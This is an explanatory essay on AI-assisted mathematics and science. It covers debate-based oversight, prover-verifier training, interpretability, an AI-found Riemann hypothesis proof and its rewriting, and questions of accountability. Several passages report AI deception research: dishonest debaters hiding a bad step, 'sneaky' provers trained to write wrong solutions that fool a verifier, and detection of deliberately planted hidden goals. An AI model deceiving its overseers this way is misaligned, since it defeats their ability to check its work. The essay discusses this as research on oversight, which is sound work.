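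A dishonest debater may also be able to hide a mistake in a long argument. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, the honest debater may know the conclusion is false but be unable to find the bad step. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a version of debate in which one system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. They proved that the honest side can win without much more computing power than its opponent, as long as small errors in those estimates don't change the conclusion much. A long chain in which every step has to hold doesn't meet this condition. If each of 1,000 independent steps is 99.9% likely to be right, the chance that all of them are right is 37%, but if each is 99.8% likely, the chance falls to 14%. Long mathematical proofs are chains of this kind, and a proof checker is a much better judge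 of them.

Nobody knows how well debate will work as the gap in ability between debaters and judge grows. Joshua Engels and colleagues tried to estimate this in 2025 from contests between models. They calculated that oversight by debate would succeed about 52% of the time if the AI system were 400 Elo points stronger than its overseer. In chess, a player with that advantage would score about 91%. Three other kinds of oversight they studied did much worse. The estimate comes from simplified games, so it is weak evidence of how well debate would work on any particular scientific question.

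### Solutions for a weaker checker

Developers can also train a model to write solutions that are easy to check. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2024 with school-level math word problems. In each round, they trained a small model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and then trained a larger model, the prover, to write solutions that the verifier would rate highly. They rewarded the prover for highly rated solutions that were correct when it was in its "helpful" role, and for highly rated solutions that were wrong when it was in its "sneaky" role. They then trained the verifier on the sneaky solutions, which made it harder to fool in the next round.

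The researchers also asked people to check solutions under time pressure. When they trained a model only to get correct answers, people made nearly twice as many errors checking its solutions as they had before the training. When they trained with the verifier instead, people became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions as training went on, even though no person took part in the training. Solutions that are easy for a small model to check are apparently also easier for a hurried person to check, at least in school mathematics.

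The method had two drawbacks. The prover gained only about half as much accuracy as it would have from training on correct answers alone. The sneaky prover's solutions also became harder for people to judge, so the method could be used to train a model to deceive. A developer would have to make sure that the model answered users only in its helpful role.

DeepSeek used a related method on much harder mathematics in November 2025. Its model DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to write proofs in ordinary language from a verifier's grades, and a further check discouraged the verifier from reporting flaws that weren't there. With a large amount of computation, the model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a mathematics competition for university students. Models can evidently learn to write proofs that satisfy a strict AI grader, but people may not find those proofs easy to check. Training with a grader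 as capable as the prover also encourages clear writing less than training with a small one does.

### Testing explanations against the model's internals

Debate and training for checkable solutions don't require a model to report what produced its answer. To find out, researchers can compare the model's explanation with what happens inside it, as Anthropic did with Claude's arithmetic. The best evidence in this field, called interpretability, comes from changing something inside the model and observing the effect. For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state where Dallas is located" with "Austin". When the researchers replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, it answered "Sacramento". So Claude had used the intermediate step of identifying Texas, and if it had explained its answer by saying that Dallas is in Texas, the explanation would have been faithful.

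In 2025, Anthropic reported that the method captured only a fraction of Claude's computation, even on short prompts. Scientific arguments can be many thousands of words long, but Anthropic found that a person needed a few hours to understand the result for a prompt of only tens of words.

Newer tools are quicker, because AI does much of the interpreting. In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues tested three that read a model's activations, the numbers inside it as it processes text. One answers questions about the activations, another describes them in words, and the third splits them into labelled features. The researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a transcript of a smaller model's behaviour and a claim that a specific edit to the prompt would change that behaviour, as renaming "max" and "min" did for Gemma. Claude estimated the probability that the claim was true, either from the transcript alone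 or with up to five uses of one tool.

None of the tools improved predictions for either of the two models being studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and after Claude Fable 5 had searched overnight for better ways to use the tools. The tools' outputs usually mentioned the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. When a change to the prompt did alter the behaviour, the tool that describes activations in words explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of cases.

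The same kinds of tools had done well in earlier tests, in which an AI agent had to discover a hidden goal or secret that researchers had trained into a model. Success at finding what people deliberately put into a model may not carry over to behaviour that arose by itself. In 2024, Wen and colleagues found that a method for detecting deliberately planted deception failed to detect misleading answers that had emerged from training on approval. But Karvonen and colleagues let the tools only read the activations, because changing them would have come close to running the experiment whose result Claude had to predict. Their result therefore doesn't count against interventions like the one that changed a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento.

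For now, changing the prompt may be the most practical way to test an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues automated this, and a full investigation of one behaviour takes 5–15 experiments and costs about $1–2. They also used the results to train models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers. The trained models predicted substantially better on new behaviours, and also on planted hints, which their training had not included. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words had mixed results. A scientist could already ask such a model whether it would have reached the same conclusion without a particular piece of data, then remove the data to check.

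## Whether people can come to understand a machine's result afterwards

Even if a model can't explain its answer, people can study the answer once they know it is right. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the best example. Proof checkers verified it within about a day, so mathematicians could turn almost at once to why it works.

On the day of the release, Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. The most digested was a proof that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without friction, can break down in finite time, because it had a paper that people could read. Second was a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations with no outside force. Its general strategy was clear, but somebody still had to write a proper proof. The Riemann proof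 came last because it existed only as Lean code. All three results had Lean code, so the ranking did not measure correctness. Tao expected digestion to take some time, but noted that mathematicians at least had a human author to ask. That helps less than usual because Alpöge had not mastered large parts of the argument himself.

### From 17 million lines to 76,000

Five days later Luke Sernau, with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted *grh-lean*, a much shorter Lean proof of the same five theorems. It has a compact edition and a longer, more readable one, and the Lean community based its main version on the longer edition.

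| Version | Files | Lines |
|---|---|---|
| Alpöge's release, 20 November | 175,187 | 17,374,215 |
| The same proof tidied by volunteers, 25 November | 47,885 | 14,583,569 |
| The Lean community's main version, 26 November | 802 | 478,591 |
| Sernau's compact edition, 25 November | 794 | 112,827 |

About 76,000 lines of the compact edition are code, according to Fukui (2026), in *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*.

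In *Pruned or Rewritten?*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) asked whether the proof had shrunk because unneeded material was deleted or because the proof was rewritten. They compared the volunteers' version with the community's main one. The main theorems depended, directly or indirectly, on nearly 95% of the definitions and lemmas in the volunteers' version, so deleting the rest would have reduced the total length of its definitions and lemmas by only 2.8%. Of the 26,018 definitions and lemmas in the new version, only 47 matched an old one, and nine of those were statements the rewriters had to keep.

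The new version has about 33 times fewer definitions and lemmas. The average lemma is still about 13.6 lines long and uses existing libraries such as Mathlib about as often as before, so the rewriters didn't save space by putting more into each lemma or relying more on libraries. This is good evidence that most of the original's length came from how Claude proved the theorem and not from the theorem itself.

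The rewriting is weaker evidence that people understand the proof, because Claude helped with it and nobody outside the project knows how much of the work people did. Takamatsu and colleagues quote Sernau's own description of the result: it "has passed machine checks only" and "No mathematician has read it through".

### The main idea

People can nevertheless say roughly how the argument goes. Let R(x) measure how far the primes up to x, suitably weighted, depart from their expected density. A zero of the zeta function with real part β makes R(x) swing up and down by about x^(β−1). If β is ½, the swings are about 1/√x, or 0.00001 when x is ten billion. If β were 0.6, they would be about 0.0001 (ignoring constant factors), and the ratio between the two would grow with x. So if R(x) never rises much above 1/√x, no zero can have a real part greater than ½. This also rules out any zero to the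 left of ½ that the hypothesis forbids, because the zeta function's symmetry means it would have a mirror image to the right.

*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, an online guide, describes the proof as one hard estimate, the bound on R, and two "well-understood transformations" of it. Mathematicians have long known how to do these transformations.

To get it, the proof builds a large family of automorphic forms, which are functions with a great deal of symmetry, and estimates a kind of volume for the family in two ways. One estimate is an upper bound that gets smaller as R gets larger. The other is a lower bound. Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, combines them into a single inequality. If two nearly equal dimensions are treated as equal, it becomes

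A − 3L ≤ A − mR + L + 2I

Here A is a quantity common to both estimates, L and I are error terms, R is the prime error up to scaling and some small corrections, and m is the number of steps in a chain of theta lifts. A theta lift is a standard way of turning automorphic forms for one group of symmetries into forms for another. A cancels, which leaves

R ≤ (4L + 2I)/m

A longer chain therefore forces the prime error to be smaller. After scaling, the error terms grow no faster than x raised to an arbitrarily small power. With a chain of about √x steps, R is then at most about 1/√x, as the first part of the argument requires.

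The chain seems to be the main novelty. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found a new way to prove cases of an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis with polynomials in place of whole numbers. To count the solutions of an equation, he built a function that is zero many times over at every solution. The function's degree limits how many zeros it can have, which limits the number of solutions. Being zero many times over has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, but in the new proof each theta lift acts like one more repetition. Alpöge set out to transfer Stepanov's method to whole numbers, and he credits Claude with suggesting a chain of length √x.

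The proof mostly uses known mathematics. Tao's first impression was that it used the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and on the Langlands programme, which links number theory to automorphic forms. Liu says that his version relies only on results already in the literature and on proofs he gives himself. If he is right, mathematicians had the tools but had not seen that combining them in this way would work.

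### What people have written and what nobody has read

Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide to the proof on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, written with the help of Claude, Codex and Gemini. It covers only the zeta function itself. It uses already familiar mathematics to derive the Riemann hypothesis from the hard estimate, but it doesn't prove the estimate. It reduces the estimate to 13 hypotheses in classical language, none of which it proves outright.

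Liu's nearly 700-page paper follows Sernau's arrangement and aims to prove everything in ordinary mathematical prose. It shows that someone could write the argument in that form within about ten days. But AI tools helped with drafting, reasoning and checking, and no kernel has verified the prose. A written proof can differ from its Lean counterpart, as happened with Navier–Stokes, so readers will have to check Liu's paper for themselves.

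Specialists are already explaining the proof to one another. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* describes hundreds of mathematicians crowding into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about it. A lecture can convey a strategy, but hardly the hundreds of pages of estimates it depends on. Three other mathematicians have proposed an open online collaboration, partly to produce a proof that people can read. In *oai-math-revised*, Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) have similarly invited students and enthusiasts, as well as professors, to rewrite OpenAI's October results more clearly.

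Fukui, a forensic psychiatrist writing as an outsider to mathematics, calls the gap between knowing that the theorem is true and knowing why an "understanding debt". He argues that somebody has to close this gap because "methods only travel through minds". The early evidence for that claim is mixed. On 29 November, Liu and the company Axiom separately released preprints extending the result to many other zeta functions. Both used the same basic strategy but extended it in different ways. Normally this would be a strong sign that people had understood the method. However, Liu used AI extensively for the 700-page paper and Axiom's business is AI mathematics, so the method may have spread partly through machines.

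### How many fields the proof draws on

A proof may be hard to follow because no single person knows all the subjects it combines. The neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure this, with Claude's help, in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*. He grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields of mathematics and assigned the steps of five Lean proofs to those fields. AI had found the proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result. People had found the other three, including the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

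The Riemann proof scored highest on both of Zador's measures. Its steps were spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, and in 29% of the cases where one step uses another, the two steps came from different fields. Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that he generated everything automatically. He sorted whole files into fields by their names and the names of the results in them, and used an even rougher method for Fermat and Navier–Stokes.

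Five proofs of five different theorems also can't show whether the number of fields a proof draws on depends on the use of AI or on the theorem. A human proof of the Riemann hypothesis might have needed just as many fields. Running the analysis on both Alpöge's code and Sernau's would at least show how much of the breadth remains in a shorter proof. A team could still understand a proof that spans 12 fields, much as the physicists in Hardwig's example each held part of the evidence for their result.

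### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess allows a more direct test, because researchers can measure whether people play better after studying a machine. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In a 2025 study, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract ideas from it that were new to strong players, and then to teach those ideas.

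The researchers began with positions in which AlphaZero's search had chosen one line of play over a worse one. They looked for directions in the network's internal activations that consistently separated the better lines from the worse, and treated each as a candidate concept. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero that didn't know the concept on positions illustrating it, then checked whether that version chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. They also kept only concepts that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than they fitted human games.

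Four leading grandmasters then each solved puzzles based on three or four of the concepts, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts in words. All four did better on the final set, by 6 to 42 percentage points.

These gains are limited evidence that the players learned the concepts. Each set had only 12 or 16 puzzles, and solving one more puzzle out of 16 raises a score by 6 points. For a player with a 35% chance of solving any puzzle, the scores on two sets of 16 would typically differ by about 17 points by chance. If each grandmaster had been equally likely to do better or worse the second time, all four would have done better one time in 16. The study also had no comparison group that practised on unrelated AlphaZero positions, so the players may have learned the concepts or just got used to puzzles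 where the best move looks odd.

Another limitation is that the teachability test removed the concepts a weaker network couldn't learn from examples, which are probably the ones people would have found hardest. So the study suggests that strong players can learn some of what AlphaZero knows, but it doesn't show whether they could learn the rest.

### Long and untidy, or beyond people

The machine's reasoning in the Riemann case may have been only long and untidy. The rewriting supports this reading, as does Alpöge's remark that Theorem 1 of his 250,000-page draft began with the observation that a number other than ½ must be either greater or less than ½. He expects much shorter arguments to follow.

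The other reading is that people will never understand part of the argument, however much anyone simplifies it. Its supporters can point out that AI helped with most of the simplifying so far, and that nobody has read even the short version through. They can also cite the four-colour theorem, which after fifty years of effort still has no proof that people can check without a computer. Both readings could be right about different parts of the argument. Mathematicians may come to understand why a chain of theta lifts controls the primes without ever holding in mind all the estimates that keep the error terms small.

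If the second reading is right, independent attempts to shorten the proof should stop making progress while it is still far too long to read. If the proof instead gets steadily shorter, towards a few hundred pages that specialists can teach to students, that would support the first reading. Length alone can mislead, though, because a very short proof may be harder to follow than a longer one.

A better test is to ask experts to work out, without AI help, what would happen if the proof were changed. By the simplified inequality above, a chain of x^0.4 steps would rule out only zeros with real part above 0.6. A chain of x^0.6 steps would seem to force R below x^−0.6, which is impossible because the known zeros on the line already make R swing by about 1/√x. So some step must fail when the chain is too long. Someone who understands the proof should be able to say which step fails and why, and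 Lean could check the answer.

In chess, researchers could teach one group of players the concepts that failed the teachability test, while a second group studies random AlphaZero positions for the same length of time. If the first group learned some of the rejected concepts, a weaker network's failure to learn a concept would be a poor guide to whether people can learn it.

Success in such tests would show that people can learn to use the idea. Failure would be harder to interpret, because people who haven't learned it after a month, or even fifty years, may only need a better explanation.

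## Who answers for errors, and how research practice is changing

People who can't follow how a machine reached a result may still want to know who will answer for it if it is wrong. When a colleague's measurements are wrong, other scientists can demand an explanation, and a colleague who was careless or dishonest may lose a job or a reputation. A neural network has no job or reputation to lose. Koskinen (2023) argues in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that philosophers' usual account of trust in science therefore fails to cover research that depends on opaque AI.

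### Koskinen's argument

Hardwig observed that scientists depend on colleagues whose work they can't check. Many philosophers think this takes trust as well as reliance. Following Annette Baier, they hold that trust can be betrayed, while reliance can only be disappointed. A climber relies on a rope, but the rope doesn't wrong her if it snaps. A biologist who trusts a colleague's cell counts expects her to have followed the agreed procedure, and can blame her if she made the numbers up. This kind of trust makes sense only towards someone who can take responsibility. It has some support, because scientists document their work and review one another's, but they also have to trust the people who do the documenting and reviewing.

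Instruments fit this account as long as somebody understands them. A biologist who doesn't know how her microscope works trusts its designers, just as people who cross a bridge trust its engineers, because the designers understand the microscope and can answer for the choices they made. Some of those choices involve values, such as how many false alarms to accept in order to miss fewer tumours.

Koskinen then brings in Humphreys's idea of essential opacity. If nobody can grasp how an AI system reaches its results, nobody can take full, informed responsibility for them. Scientists still depend on the system, but there is no longer a person behind it who understands what they don't. She concludes that no existing theory fits both what these scientists do and the kind of trust that philosophers say science needs, but not that scientists should stop using the system.

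Koskinen considers several solutions. She thinks Durán and Formanek's reliabilism describes current practice well, but that it justifies only reliance and leaves out responsibility. Another proposal treats the scientist and the AI system as one extended agent, with the human responsible for what it does. Some philosophers allow this only if the human can monitor the instrument, which opacity prevents. Andy Clark drops that condition, but people would then be vouching for processes they know nothing about. Ronald Giere held that the Hubble Space Telescope and its staff form a single system for producing knowledge, in which only the people can deserve praise or blame. Koskinen finds this view compatible with the usual account of trust, but it still leaves nobody who understands the opaque part.

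### Responsibility without full understanding

Ortmann replied that scientists can trust the people who tested the system. In *Foundation models for research*, Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven (2025) would likewise keep the word "trust" for people and their organisations, and say only that we rely on models and AI agents. They worry that calling a model trustworthy obscures who is responsible for it.

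They also discuss a less demanding idea of trust from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. In her view, trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to meet it. Passengers can trust a pilot to land safely because she took on that commitment with the job, whether or not she feels any goodwill towards them.

Hawley's idea suggests that Koskinen asks for too much. A company selling a drug whose mechanism nobody knows can still commit to running proper trials and to withdrawing the drug if it harms patients. The developer of an opaque model can make similar commitments. People can also make some of the value choices themselves. Suppose a network reads 1,000 scans, 50 of which show a tumour. At one setting it misses 10 tumours and raises 20 false alarms, and at another it misses 3 and raises 90. A hospital can choose between these settings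 without knowing how the network works, and whoever chooses can defend accepting 70 more false alarms to catch 7 more tumours.

Koskinen's argument still applies to trade-offs that nobody thought to measure, such as a setting that works badly for one group of patients. Someone can agree beforehand to take the blame for such errors but can't have made an informed decision about them.

### An author who could not vouch for his proof

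Mathematicians had a version of this argument in November. Brian Conrad, a number theorist at Stanford, told the New York Times that it was "frankly completely outrageous" of Alpöge to release a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he did not fully understand. The mathematician who blogs as Persiflage (2026), in *Initial Thoughts on RH*, disagreed, asking whether Alpöge should have thrown the proof in the trash. On this view, Alpöge wasn't claiming credit in the traditional sense. He had found a book containing a proof and taken it off the shelf, and now everyone could try to read it. (Persiflage later agreed with a critic that this wording makes Alpöge sound too passive.)

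The volunteers who ran the kernels could answer for the checks, even though Alpöge couldn't answer for every step of the argument. This is close to what Ortmann recommends, and it seems good enough for correctness. But authors are also responsible for giving credit. Lean doesn't record where an idea came from, so running a kernel can't show whether 17 million lines of code reuse somebody's argument without credit.

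### Rules for authors

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) holds human authors alone responsible for correctness and for citing earlier work, whatever tools they used. They should disclose those tools and provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate". Professional bodies might also require a human description of the central argument, or an outside review before submission. A working group of 16 published the declaration in June, the International Mathematical Union endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

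Disclosing AI use takes an author a few minutes and helps referees see what to check more closely, such as the references. But authors can hide their AI use, and they will be tempted to if colleagues think less of papers that mention AI. Taking responsibility for a paper's correctness can be far more work than disclosure. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) describes how the mathematician Martin Hairer does it. He tries to break the argument, traces its sources, rewrites it in his own words, and discloses when AI has materially affected the mathematics.

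The declaration's drafters also insist on peer-reviewed publication, saying that blog posts and press releases can't replace it. This requirement makes sense for papers without a formal proof, as OpenAI's three withdrawals showed, but it fits the Riemann proof less well. Alpöge released that proof with only a short note, and within a day it had passed stricter checks of correctness than referees could have done in a year.

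In January 2023 *Nature* announced that it would not accept a language model as an author, because authors are accountable for their work and a model can't be. It also told researchers to document their use of such tools. The preprint archive arXiv adopted a similar policy that year, making everyone who signs a paper fully responsible for its contents, however they were produced. In October 2025 its computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review, because AI had made them so quick to write that moderators couldn't keep up. The change saves moderators time, but honest authors must now wait for a journal or conference to review their work first.

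None of these rules would detect an error in an AI agent's work. They determine whom to blame once somebody else has found one.

### Records of what an agent did

In July 2026, Mo proposed observable workflows to detect errors. Research software would automatically log an agent's prompts, outputs, model version and settings. It would also link each conclusion to the data and analyses behind it, so that if someone corrected a dataset, the software could flag everything that depended on it. Mo sees these records as a substitute for the questions and sanctions that help keep human colleagues honest. At the time, no major journal required authors to submit such records.

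Logs would be most useful against selective reporting. If a log shows that an agent tried 20 analyses before one worked, a reader can hold each analysis to a false-positive rate of 0.25% instead of 5%, which keeps the chance of any false positive among them to at most 5%. A log would have helped much less with the A-Lab, whose software misidentified its compounds, because the software could have recorded every step accurately and still reached the wrong identifications.

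Somebody also has to read the logs. Mo suggests automated checks on everything, human inspection of random samples and flagged items, and a full review of high-stakes claims. How much the sampling catches depends on how common a flaw is. Suppose a person inspects 100 of an agent's 10,000 decisions, chosen at random:

| Decisions with the flaw | Chance that the sample includes at least one |
|---|---|
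| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 500 | 99% |

Sampling therefore works well for finding recurring mistakes but poorly for finding a single fatal one. Mo also acknowledges other drawbacks. Logs take up storage and can expose sensitive data, small research groups may struggle with the paperwork, and scientists may explore less freely if the software records every half-formed idea.

AI could read the logs to save labour. Mo objects that somebody would then have to verify that AI, and so on until a human makes a judgement. But that judgement may take very little work if the AI reports a specific error that a person can look up.

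### AI as a referee

On the day Alpöge released his proof, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a rival one in *Hurried Announcement* (2026). Alessandro Masullo had written the 940-page draft without AI. Conrad had been studying it closely for months, and Vakil wrote that it was "so far looking good". They had hoped to spend a year polishing it before making it public. About eight hours later, according to Torres, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they found with the help of different AI models.

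Those reports settled little by themselves. Persiflage already doubted the draft and had received several AI analyses of it, but didn't take them seriously at first because ChatGPT often raises serious objections to errors that are easy to fix. Stronger evidence came from a public project in which, according to McBurnett, about ninety people and their coding agents formalised the draft in Lean. They found 293 statements that were false as printed. Many of these could be easily fixed slips, such as a missing condition. The project also showed that the whole argument depends on one step equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself.

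That step is equivalent to the hypothesis, so it is true if the hypothesis is true, but a proof that assumes the step has assumed what it was meant to prove. Citing Alpöge's proof at that point would fill the gap and make the other 940 pages unnecessary.

AI seems to be useful as a referee when it raises an objection, since a mathematician can check whether the objection holds. A report of no errors is harder to interpret. Suppose half of all draft proofs have a fatal gap, and a model detects the gap 70% of the time and never raises a false alarm. A draft in which it finds no gap would still have a 23% chance of containing one (0.15 out of 0.65).

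Masullo's draft had the backing described in the usual account of scientific trust. Vakil was relying on Conrad, a respected expert whom he could question and who had a reputation to lose. The draft still had a gap, while the proof whose author couldn't vouch for it held up. Having accountable people involved evidently doesn't make a claim correct, but it did help with the correction, because Vakil could pass on the bad news under his own name the same day.

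### Who does the checking, and for what reward

In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) expects AI-generated proofs to accumulate faster than people can verify, explain and referee them or work them into textbooks. He cites a test in which four AI systems tried ten research problems whose solutions had never been posted online. Experts accepted at least one solution to seven of the ten. The computing cost tens to hundreds of dollars per problem, which may well be less than the value of the time an expert needs to referee one difficult proof.

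That time is mostly unpaid. Caltech was due to host an event in October 2026 where participants would use $2 million in AI credits from Anthropic and OpenAI to try to solve open problems. The *Open Letter about the Mathathon* complained that mathematicians would spend the following weeks and months verifying the output without pay or credit.

Tao wants mathematicians to give less credit for being first to prove something, and more for exposition, refereeing and what he calls canonicalization, in which a result gets "its right proof rather than its first proof". He would let journals use AI to filter out submissions with incoherent writing or missing attributions, much as they already screen for plagiarism, but he would keep human referees. He also suggests that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. In his view, a proof that no human can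 explain is incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

The talk would expose authors who had prompted a model and understood little of its answer. It probably wouldn't expose a subtle error, because people can explain a wrong proof fluently. Applied strictly, the rule would have kept Alpöge's proof out of the journals in November, but it need not have stopped him from releasing the code. Tao's rule is compatible with Persiflage's objection to throwing away unexplained proofs, as long as mathematicians can release those proofs somewhere.

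Changing what earns credit is risky, as Tao himself explains. He quotes Goodhart's law, that a measure which becomes a target "ceases to be a good measure", and argues that AI is unusually good at meeting such targets without achieving what they were meant to measure. If universities started counting expositions and referee reports, AI could mass-produce those too. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the Riemann proof was largely the work of three AI systems under his direction. Tao also warns that a proof can be too smoothly written. Human authors tend to leave traces of what they found hard, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers can use these to see where to slow down. Universities would have to reward expositions that people had learned from, and it takes years to find out which ones those are.

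### Proofs that need a big computer

Some published proofs can be checked only with equipment that most people don't have. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* lists among its values that understanding a proof should require, in principle, "no proprietary knowledge or equipment". Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem fell short of that, since Buzzard could compile it only on a large machine that Anthropic lent him. A reviewer who depends on equipment from the team under review is in an awkward position, even if nobody does anything wrong.

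A university department could afford to compile such a proof, since cloud companies rent out machines about as large as the one Buzzard borrowed for roughly $5 to $20 an hour. A student or a mathematician in a poorer country might not be able to, and would also need to know how to run unfamiliar code safely. Buzzard writes on Xena that he isolated the code first because AI-generated programs could in theory delete his files. Rewriting a proof to make it shorter helps much more than renting a large machine. Sernau's rewritten proof of the Riemann hypothesis has less than 2% as many lines as the original.

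Equal access to the systems that find the results is much harder to achieve. Persiflage couldn't tell how much of Alpöge's success came from skill and how much from better models and more computing power. For a theorem, unequal access affects only who gets the credit, because others can check the proof without the model. In the empirical sciences, it can also affect whether anyone can test the claim. Bruynseels and colleagues note that Google DeepMind withheld AlphaFold 3's code for six months after announcing the model. During that time, outside biologists could not fully examine it. The Leiden group wants governments to pay for public computing and research laboratories to be financially independent of industry. Both would be expensive, and neither would require a company to share its best model.

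### Results that stay secret

Researchers sometimes have good reasons not to publish at all. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had told the US government about cryptographic weaknesses found through their AI research. According to their joint statement of 5 December, the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and the companies have restricted access to the findings. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause this research and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies did not announce a pause in their statement. Shafi Goldwasser, one of the inventors of interactive proofs, argued that month for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories.

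Outsiders can't tell whether the weaknesses are real, or whether "no immediate threat" is right. They have to take the companies' word, and both companies have a commercial interest in appearing capable and careful. One remedy is to let a few independent cryptographers examine the findings in confidence and report publicly on how serious they are. Everyone else would then trust named people with reputations to lose, the arrangement Koskinen's philosophers had in mind.

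Goldwasser's own research offers another possibility. In a zero-knowledge proof, a prover convinces a verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else. Suppose she wants to prove that two networks are identical except for how their points are numbered, while keeping secret the renumbering that turns one into the other. In each round, she publishes a new scrambled copy, the verifier flips a coin to pick one of the two originals, and she shows how the copy matches it. If the originals were different, the copy could match only one of them, so she would fail at least half the time, and her chance of passing 20 rounds would be less than one in a million. The verifier never sees how the two originals match each other.

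Similar methods exist for any claim that has an efficiently checkable certificate, including the claim to have a Lean proof of a particular theorem. A laboratory could in principle use such a method to show that it had proved something about a cipher. But it would have to publish the theorem, and an attacker who read that a certain cipher can be broken in a certain number of steps would already know where to look. The general methods also rely on cryptography, so the laboratory would have to choose a method that its own discovery had not weakened.
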